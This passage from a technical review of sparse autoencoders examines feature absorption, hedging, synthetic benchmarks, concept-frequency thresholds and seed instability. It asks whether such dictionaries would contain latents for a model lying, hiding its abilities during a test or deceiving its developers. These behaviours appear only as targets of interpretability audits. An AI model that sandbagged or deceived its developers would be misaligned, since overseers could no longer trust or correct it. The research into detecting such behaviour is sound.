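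An L1 penalty still encourages latents to split when two are allowed to fire together. Representing a point halfway between two perpendicular latents incurs a penalty of 1.41 using both of them, but only 1 using a new latent that points straight at it. The same arithmetic applies in absorption. In a dictionary for the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total firing. An auditor interested in months would find many latents, but each would cover only a small part of the concept.

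### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate for a letter as the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if it passes three tests:

- All the main latents for the letter, including any that belong to a split, are silent on it, although the probe gets it right.
- The latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.
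- That latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters, and was higher at low L0 and in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. Absorption also appeared in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhang and colleagues later also found that absorption increases with width and sparsity.

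The rise with width makes training larger dictionaries a less promising way to find missing concepts. A wider dictionary has room for a larger number of specific latents, and each can activate in place of a general latent in some cases.

The metric probably underestimates how much absorption occurs. It requires one dominant absorbing latent, so it misses words where two or more latents share the absorbed direction. It also requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption.

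The ablation test also cannot detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will produce the answer. Changing the word's activation after that has little effect on the output, so an ablation there cannot show which latent carried the letter. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in later layers. They suggest measuring it by how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, which works at any layer but does not provide causal evidence.

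The mechanism may be general, but in more recent measurements the rate varies so much between models that a rate measured on one is a poor guide to the rate in another. Using SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, Jin and colleagues report an average absorption score of 0.19 for ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In layer 20 of two larger models, the score was 0.147 for Llama-3-8B and only 0.007 for Qwen3-8B.

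Recall can also be low because a dictionary has no proper representation of the general concept. Zhang and colleagues found this in ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50. The main latents for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, even though they allowed up to 11 main latents per letter, and no other latent had absorbed the missed words. Searching the more specific latents for the letter would therefore have been pointless.

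### Too few latents

Absorption requires one latent for the parent and another for the child. When there is room for only one latent, the result is feature hedging, which Chanin and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper of that name. An example is an autoencoder with only one latent for the same two features as before, where the parent appears in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%.

If that latent represents the parent exactly, it misses the child entirely on the 5% of inputs with both features. The squared error on those inputs is 1, so the average error is 0.05. If the latent instead tilts slightly towards the child, until the child's component is about a quarter of the parent's, the error on inputs with both features falls to about 0.55, while the error on inputs with the parent alone rises from 0 to about 0.05. The average error is then 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.038, nearly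 a quarter less than before. In the trained SAE, the child's component was also about a quarter of the parent's.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this tilt. The child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often. A stronger penalty can help when two features are only weakly correlated and each sometimes occurs alone. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent that either.

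Hedging and absorption distort the general latent in opposite ways. When the child is present, a hedged parent latent fires more strongly, while an absorbed one fires weakly or not at all. Absorption leaves the child with its own latent, which has the parent's direction mixed in. After hedging, the child has no latent of its own and appears in the dictionary only as a small component of a latent that seems to be about something else.

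To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had represented parts of concepts that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They compared this shift with the shift along random directions and with the shift in a copy of the dictionary trained for equally long without new latents. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. In one case, the new latent responded to links to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links and elsewhere.

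### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix concepts if too few can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 synthetic features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

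At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an average reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which here would favour the wrong dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is too low. When an input contains more features than the number of latents allowed to fire, some feature j is left out. Tilting the latent for another feature i towards j by a small amount ε reduces the error on inputs where j is left out in proportion to ε. On inputs where j is absent or has its own latent firing, the tilt increases the error only in proportion to ε². For a small enough tilt, the reduction is larger than the increase, so training moves away from the correct solution. The proof uses an SAE without biases.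 In their experiments with ordinary SAEs, only correlated features mixed.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 that was too low and then raised it to the correct value, many latents remained wrong. Starting with an L0 that was too high and then lowering it did not cause this problem.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so the right L0 has to be estimated from indirect signs. Mixing makes decoder directions more similar, and in the synthetic data this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on 16 latents also worked best near that value. These results suggest that the right L0 for layer 12 is about 200–250, while most public dictionaries reportedly have an L0 below 100.

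This is hard to reconcile with the first-letter results. In layers 0–12, the best single latents for letters came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25–50. The two tests differ, however, because a classifier with 16 latents can combine several imperfect ones, whereas the letter test relies on one. The best L0 also differed between letters, so there may be no value that suits every concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others, and they recommend their similarity measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

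### Whether rare concepts suffer more

Jin and colleagues compared how common each of the 26 letters was with its absorption rate in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Common letters had slightly more absorption, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (p = 0.041), though the ordinary correlation was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.135). Rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1. If absorption had mainly affected rare concepts instead, that alone might have put many safety-relevant ones at a disadvantage.

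This gives no sign that rare concepts suffer more, but the evidence is weak. There are only 26 data points, and common letters also tend to start more different words. S may lose more cases than Q because it has more specific words to lose them to, in which case the correlation reflects how many different words a letter starts rather than how common the letter is. Jin and colleagues ran the check to see whether their own training method neglects rare features. They describe the dictionary only as a BatchTopK SAE, so they may have trained it with their own method, which reduces absorption.

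Even the rarest letter is probably far more common in training text than a model's representation of something like deceiving its developers. An absorption rate also doesn't cover concepts so rare that the dictionary has no latent for them.

### What this predicts for lying

A concept seems more likely to be hidden because it is broad than because it is rare. In the worked example, the parent latent lost 20% of its cases to one child, and the losses add up with more children. If ten specific kinds of lie each made up 8% of all lies, and each had a latent that absorbed the general feature, the general latent for lying would fire on only the remaining 20%.

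Absorption should hide specific harmful topics less than it hides a general concept like dishonesty. Phishing emails and nerve agents each have their own vocabulary, and a wide dictionary has room to split such topics into many narrow latents. The "short" latent still fired on its own word after it absorbed the letter S. An auditor might therefore find many latents for harmful subjects but only patchy coverage of dishonesty, even if the model represents both clearly. This is an inference from the mechanism and from results on spelling, and none of the experiments above tested it.

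The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that lying has child features, meaning more specific features that rarely occur without it. A medicine feature cannot absorb much of a lying feature, because most medical text is honest. Absorption would require a feature such as "fake cure", which is rarely present without a falsehood. If the model instead represents a medical lie as medicine plus lying, with no separate feature for the combination, the two are nearly independent and the lying latent should keep its recall. The assumption does hold for first letters, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S.

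Dalili and Mahdavi have extended the measurement from letters to families of related concepts in GPT-2, but not to behaviours such as lying. A direct test would need examples of a model telling many kinds of lie, and a probe to confirm that the model's activations represent lying in each kind. Researchers could then measure the general lying latent's recall for each kind and, where that latent fails to activate, use ablation to look for a specific latent that carries the lying direction instead.

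## Tests on synthetic data where the true concepts are known

Synthetic data let researchers count the features that an SAE's dictionary misses, which they can't do for a language model because nobody has the full list of its features. Researchers choose a list of feature directions, add up random selections of them to make artificial activations, train an SAE on these activations alone, and compare its dictionary with the list.

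The experiments on absorption and hedging used synthetic data with at most 50 features. In February 2026, two groups published similar experiments with thousands of features and got very different results.

### How SynthSAEBench makes its data

*SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random vector of length one. To make an activation, the program randomly selects which features are present, multiplies each one's vector by a strength (typically 4 to 5), and adds the results to a constant vector. The true L0, the average number of features present in an activation, is 34.

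Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve, as word frequencies do. The most common feature is present in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 family trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. This structure creates many chances for absorption to occur. Weak random correlations also link features across trees.

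The features are crowded together, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its nearest neighbour. The benchmark paper estimates that a billion features would be this crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The recommended dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. At most a quarter of the features can therefore have their own latent. The main score pairs each latent with the feature closest to its decoder direction, treats the latent as a detector of that feature, and averages the F1 scores over all latents. Features without a latent don't lower this average, so a high score means that the latents are accurate, even if the dictionary is far from complete.

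### What the dictionaries recover

Of five types of SAE trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, the Matryoshka SAE performed best, with an F1 of about 0.88. This type trains nested dictionaries together. In these tests, the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 each had to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

Linear probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information for almost perfect detection, but the dictionaries don't use all of it. Non-linear representation can't explain this, because every feature is linear by construction. The comparison favours the probes, however, because they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature.

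Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma. At an L0 of 15, more latents died in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, despite an auxiliary loss. Giving each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

Later work improved on the F1 of 0.88. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how one of the creators had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 modify the SAE and its training in a loop. Within about two days, F1 reached 0.97, level with the probes, still with 4,096 latents. After one of the changes, the encoder computes firing strengths, compares the reconstruction with the input, and adjusts the strengths over a few rounds. A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method.

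So a narrow dictionary can detect its own features almost perfectly, but its decoder directions match the true features less closely. Their average cosine similarity with the true features rose only from 0.78 to 0.84, and even a decoder trained on the true firing strengths reached only about 0.87. The likely reason is hedging, since 4,096 directions have to represent 16,384 features. This may matter little for detecting a concept, but switching its latent on or off would also disturb other concepts.

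These gains may not carry over to language models. The post's author suspects that Claude partly over-optimised for this one synthetic model. Early tests on real activations were mixed, and the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best.

### Better reconstruction with worse recovery

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. On *SynthSAEBench*, it poorly predicted how well SAEs recovered the true concepts. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor explained variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

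The researchers varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 to see what Matching Pursuit was doing. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's F1 and its match with the true directions got worse, even though it had no dead latents. The researchers conclude that it uses accidental overlaps to reconstruct activations without learning the features behind them.

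Matching Pursuit did better in a later paper, *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which used nearly the same data with 4,096 latents. At 256 dimensions, its Matching Pursuit dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.68 with the true features, against 0.51 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. How well Matching Pursuit recovers the true features therefore seems to depend on the settings, but the mismatch between reconstruction and recovery also appears in other SAEs. Making the original benchmark's features more correlated raised explained variance for most SAEs while slightly lowering F1.

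### A harsher test, and why its figures are so much lower

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found almost only the most frequent features. These results don't necessarily conflict with the F1 of 0.88, which came from a set-up that differed in nearly every respect.

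| | *SynthSAEBench* | *Sanity Checks* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Most common feature | 2 in 5 activations | up to 1 in 16 |
| Rarest feature | 1 in 2,000 | down to 1 in 316,000 |
| Relations between features | Hierarchy and correlation | None |
| Main score | Average F1 of the latents | Share of features with a latent at cosine similarity above 0.8 |

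The 7–9% score includes features that no latent matches, whereas the 0.88 score leaves them out. A score that counted all 16,384 features in the benchmark could not exceed 25% for a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

How rare a feature is also matters. The feature frequencies in *Sanity Checks* are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about half of its features are rarer than the rarest feature in the benchmark.

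But rarity can't explain every failure. In one version of the study, every feature was present in 1 of 160 activations, and TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did almost as badly, with an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK's success means that a dictionary of this size could recover the features from these data, so the other three failed in training.

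Crowding many features into few dimensions probably made that failure more likely. According to the benchmark paper, the overlap between neighbouring features grows roughly as √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions. By that rule, neighbouring features overlap about 2.5 times as much with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions as they do in the benchmark.

Training settings also seem to matter. When the sanity-check researchers used their own settings on the benchmark's data, Matryoshka came last of their four types, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.31 at an L0 of 20. In the benchmark creators' runs, it came first of five, and the best average similarity was 0.78. The two averages may be computed differently, but that is unlikely to explain why Matryoshka went from first to last. The 7–9% is therefore not an estimate of how much real dictionaries cover, though it does show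 that a dictionary can have a respectable explained variance while missing nearly all the true features.

### Whether scores on real models can stand in for ground truth

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers judge its dictionaries by indirect scores. The second half of *Sanity Checks* tests how well dictionaries score when training has little chance of finding features. The researchers trained one version with the encoder frozen at random values and another with the decoder frozen. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

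In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the chance that any of 73,728 such latents could reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Yet with BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen dictionary explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained one. On a test of editing facts (for example, making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there), the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

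The relevant score for finding concepts is how well the single best latent classifies labelled texts. Accuracy was 72% with full training, 69% with a frozen decoder and 64% with a frozen encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong here. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still trains normally, so its latents can learn when to fire. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer baseline for detection, and it did significantly worse. Still, its accuracy was more than halfway from guessing to the trained result, presumably because some of its 73,728 random detectors will correlate with almost any concept.

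In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark's synthetic data and compared their scores on common tests with their true quality, measured against the known features. One test, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how much deleting certain latents reduces a bias deliberately introduced into a classifier. When the test deleted many latents, SAEs with better features tended to score lower. On Gemma, when 500 latents were deleted, scores on this test and a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation, fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. The most reliable score was classification accuracy averaged over 113 datasets, but even that distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE type.

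### Why rare concepts are learned slowly

Rare features did badly in the sanity-check data, and Vafaii and colleagues derive one reason from the way training updates the decoder. Suppose a latent already fires with strength 1 exactly when its concept is present, but its decoder direction d differs from the true direction d*. If the concept is present in a share ρ of inputs, the rest contribute nothing to the error, and

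average loss = ½ρ‖d − d*‖²

average gradient = ρ(d − d*)

The gradient is proportional to ρ, so plain gradient descent shrinks the decoder's error at a rate proportional to ρ. For example, if the error for a concept present in 10% of inputs halves every 1,000 steps, the error for a concept present in 0.01% of inputs halves every million steps. After 10,000 steps, the common concept has about 0.1% of its original error left, while the rare one has more than 99%.

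Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that takes relatively larger steps for weights whose gradients are usually small. This narrows the gap in learning speed between common and rare concepts, but Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the gap is still at least the square root of the frequency ratio. In the example, the SAE would still learn the rare concept about 32 times more slowly than the common one.

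Their correction multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents are active, alone and in pairs. For an isolated concept, this divides the gradient by ρ, so the common and the rare concept are learned at the same rate. ρ cancels exactly only if the activity rates in the matrix equal those in the current batch. The researchers built the correction into a new method, BeFOND, which also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents compete to reconstruct each input.

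They tested it on the benchmark's data, using 16,384 latents, one for each feature, and measured F1 on the rarest quarter of the features. They also retuned three of the standard SAEs and added extra measures against dead latents.

| Method | F1 on rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1 after retuning | Dead latents after retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 0.3 | | |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.824 | 2 | | |
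| Repeated calculation with Adam | 0.726 | 570 | | |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.524 | 149 | | |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 5,159 | 0.846 | 495 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 1,672 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 | 0.729 | 367 |

The original figures are averages over three runs, but each retuned figure comes from a single run. Retuning roughly doubled the scores of Matryoshka and BatchTopK and nearly quadrupled that of JumpReLU, which had started with half its latents dead. None of the retuned SAEs used the gradient correction, so much of the deficit on rare features was avoidable without it, and slow decoder learning cannot have been the only cause.

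BeFOND's remaining lead could come from the correction or from the way it chooses latents. To help separate the two, the researchers kept BeFOND's style of inference but trained the decoder with ordinary gradients, tuning each version separately. Full BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates, higher than the ordinary-gradient version reached after 100,000. This supports the theory, although the separate tuning means that the gradient was not the only difference.

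BeFOND's advantage was smaller on real activations. In Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents, its best single latents classified concepts with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for Matryoshka after the same amount of training. That test doesn't measure rare concepts separately, so it can't show whether BeFOND's gain on them in synthetic data carries over. BeFOND also took 12–14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

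Dividing by ρ also does not make up for missing examples. Even the rarest feature in the benchmark appears roughly 100,000 times in 200 million training samples, so this experiment did not test concepts that appear only a few dozen times in an SAE's training text.

### What the synthetic data assume

*SynthSAEBench* argues that its benchmark is a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction has little hope on a real model. That holds for linearity, but synthetic data can be harder than real data in other ways. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go, so the benchmark's settings for these are guesses. A method could fail on *Sanity Checks* because 100 dimensions are too few, and do better in a model with thousands. Success doesn't reliably transfer either, since TopK's large lead on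 that test disappeared on Gemma, where its randomly frozen versions again scored close to the trained one.

Synthetic features also have no meaning, so none of them represents a concept such as deception. No text expresses them, so researchers can't use them to test automatic labels, and no behaviour depends on them. Chanin points out that a concept a person would name may not be a single feature. The letter L, for example, may have separate features for uppercase and lowercase. Deception could also correspond to many features, in which case a dictionary could recover each of them perfectly and still have no single latent for deception.

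The experiments can predict what happens to a feature with a given frequency, strength and place in a hierarchy. In the benchmark, most features have similar average strength. When strength varied much more from one occurrence to the next, F1 fell for every SAE, because weak occurrences were hard to tell from interference. To apply these results to deception, researchers would need to know how often a model represents it in the SAE's training text, how strongly, and alongside how many narrower features, all of which the synthetic experiments take as inputs.

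## Surveys of trained dictionaries by concept counts and repeated runs

Researchers can list concepts that a real language model clearly knows and count how many have a latent in the dictionary, which shows what the dictionary leaves out. They can also train the dictionary several times from different random starting weights and check how much of it stays the same, to see how much of its content depends on chance.

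### Counting concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each one, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations gave the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially" Feynman barely counted.

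This count can be too low because it misses a latent that ranks sixth or has a poor explanation. It can also overstate the dictionary's coverage, because a latent has to fire on only one prompt. A Feynman latent that failed to fire on half of all texts about Feynman would still be counted.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

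The reconstruction may still contain the other 40%, because several latents can specify a concept jointly, as Templeton and colleagues point out. For example, one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives some support for this from image models. In its tests on labelled photographs of birds, groups of latents matched the labelled attributes better than single latents did, for all four types of SAE. An auditor who searches by label could still miss such a concept, because none of the latents in the group would carry its name.

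### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues then examined what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

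Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while elements that appear rarely or not at all did not have one. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and concepts in all four categories needed a similar frequency to have one. In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by that number, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

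| Latents trained | Share dead | Latents alive | One over the number alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

This regularity gives a rough estimate of which concepts a dictionary misses because of dead latents. The largest dictionary had 12 million live latents out of 34 million, and its threshold was near one in 12 million tokens. If all 34 million had been alive, the threshold would have been near one in 34 million. A concept that appears once in 20 million tokens probably doesn't have a latent in this dictionary, but probably would have had one if no latents had died.

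That is an extrapolation, because Templeton and colleagues did not revive the dead latents and check which concepts they came to represent. The rule comes from three dictionaries that also differed in total size, and revived latents may be less useful than those that stay alive without intervention.

Some of the 22 million "dead" latents could also detect very rare concepts, because Templeton and colleagues checked only 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has about a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of not firing in a sample that size. The actual chance of wrongly counting a latent as dead is lower for most concepts, because a latent usually fires on several tokens of a passage and weakly on related topics.

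The number of concepts between the two thresholds depends on how many rare concepts there are. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the S-shaped curve is related to Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If concepts follow this law, raising the threshold frequency by a factor of nearly three would leave just over a third as many concepts above it. The share of concepts lost would then be about the same as the share of latents that died.

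Under this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion alive latents. Rarer concepts would also require more training data if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it.

### How far to trust the regularity

Larger dictionaries match more concepts partly by chance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the matching scores of an untrained control SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues report no such control for their concept counts. But chance would not easily explain why the common elements had latents and the rare ones didn't, so I think the link with frequency is real.

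One result from the bird photographs is also consistent with the link. None of the four images retrieved through the latents that best matched "purple underparts" showed the attribute, which very few of the birds have. The paper attributes this failure to the attribute's rarity, but it is a single example.

The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The dictionary may lack features for the rare elements because the SAE saw too few examples of them, or because the model never formed distinct features for them. The model knew all of the boroughs, which favors the first explanation, but it could know them without having a separate direction for each in the middle layer. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the SAE's data while keeping the model the same.

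### Behaviours have no word to search for

It is easy to look up how often "ytterbium" occurs, but harder to find how often lying does, because most lies do not contain the word "lie", and many uses of the word have nothing to do with dishonesty. Templeton and colleagues do not estimate how often lying or refusing occurs in their SAE training data, and there seems to be no published estimate for any other dictionary. A language model could be used to estimate this by labeling a random sample of the text, but the sample would have to be very large to measure a frequency of one in 12 million.

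Twelve million tokens are about nine million words, or the length of a hundred novels. People lie to each other and refuse requests far more often than once in that much text. By this rule, a dictionary the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet should have latents for lying and refusing in general. It is much less clear that it should have one for a language model hiding its abilities during a test, or for an assistant deceiving its developers.

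The SAE's training data also contained no conversations in the format the model uses with users, so refusals by an AI assistant were probably much rarer there than in the model's actual use. Templeton and colleagues still found a latent that fired reliably on such conversations and that, in ordinary text, responds to dialogue and to assistants. A behaviour missing from the SAE's data may therefore activate a latent for something similar, whose label doesn't mention the behaviour.

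The rule may also differ for behaviours. Templeton and colleagues tested names, which appear at one place in a text. A lie can extend over fifty tokens, which might give the SAE fifty examples to learn from. But if the model represents lying only faintly at each of those tokens, a latent for lying would reduce the SAE's training loss only slightly. The threshold for behaviours could therefore be lower or higher than the one for cities and vegetables.

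If the rule roughly holds, a general latent for lying is more at risk from absorption than from rarity. Narrow behaviours that only AI systems show are more likely to have no latent at all.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with only the seed differing within each pair.

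The latents in a dictionary come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

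By this test, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

Small dictionaries are much more consistent across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of 15 latents to build a taxonomy of reasoning, and compared five seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three sizes.

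| Source | Latents | Share matched in another run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

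These rows use different models and matching rules, and the dictionary with 55% also had twice as many active latents as the two smaller ones from the same paper. But Paulo and Belrose varied only the dictionary size on Pythia, and agreement fell as the dictionary grew. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The Claude 3 Sonnet survey suggests that rare concepts need larger dictionaries, so the dictionaries that can find them may also agree less between runs.

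Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no counterpart. So the chances must be very uneven, with some latents reappearing in almost every run and others in almost none. Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one dictionary, and it levelled off above zero as they added seeds.

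Latents without a counterpart in the other dictionary scored lower for interpretability on average, but some had very good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words, so someone who had trained only that dictionary would not have found the country-name latent.

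The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, and those that fired least often in only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, similarly concludes that frequent and clear latents are stable while rare or context-specific ones vary. But Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched latents that fired more often than the fully shared ones.

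Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the public SAEs in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed. If the same latent turns up in two of these SAEs, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### What changes between runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated what the unmatched latents are in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had such a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

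About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test was easier to pass because it ignored the encoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some of the stable latents from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They then deleted four times as many unstable latents, to make up for the fact that these fire less often, and the effect was much smaller. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. Explanations of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings.

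This is only partly reassuring, because an effect averaged over ordinary text is bound to be small for anything that seldom happens, including a dangerous behaviour. The unstable latents in this study were also not very rare. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average (about one in 550), compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable latents' rate is thousands of times higher than the threshold in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, so the study provides little evidence about concepts near that threshold.

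Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model has twenty features whose directions all lie in one plane. A few directions are enough to reconstruct any point in that plane, so training does little to push the SAE toward the model's own twenty. Each run learns a different set of directions, but all of the sets describe the same plane.

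In a test on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The learned features for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true ones. Those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched less well.

In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable latents from one run also gave a good approximation of the space covered by those from another. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, this space has 59–65% as many effective dimensions as the activations, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so that is still 450 or more. I find the plane a helpful picture of how instability could arise, but these results are far from showing that most unstable latents come from a few small subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism produces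 every unstable latent.

### Whether better training removes the problem

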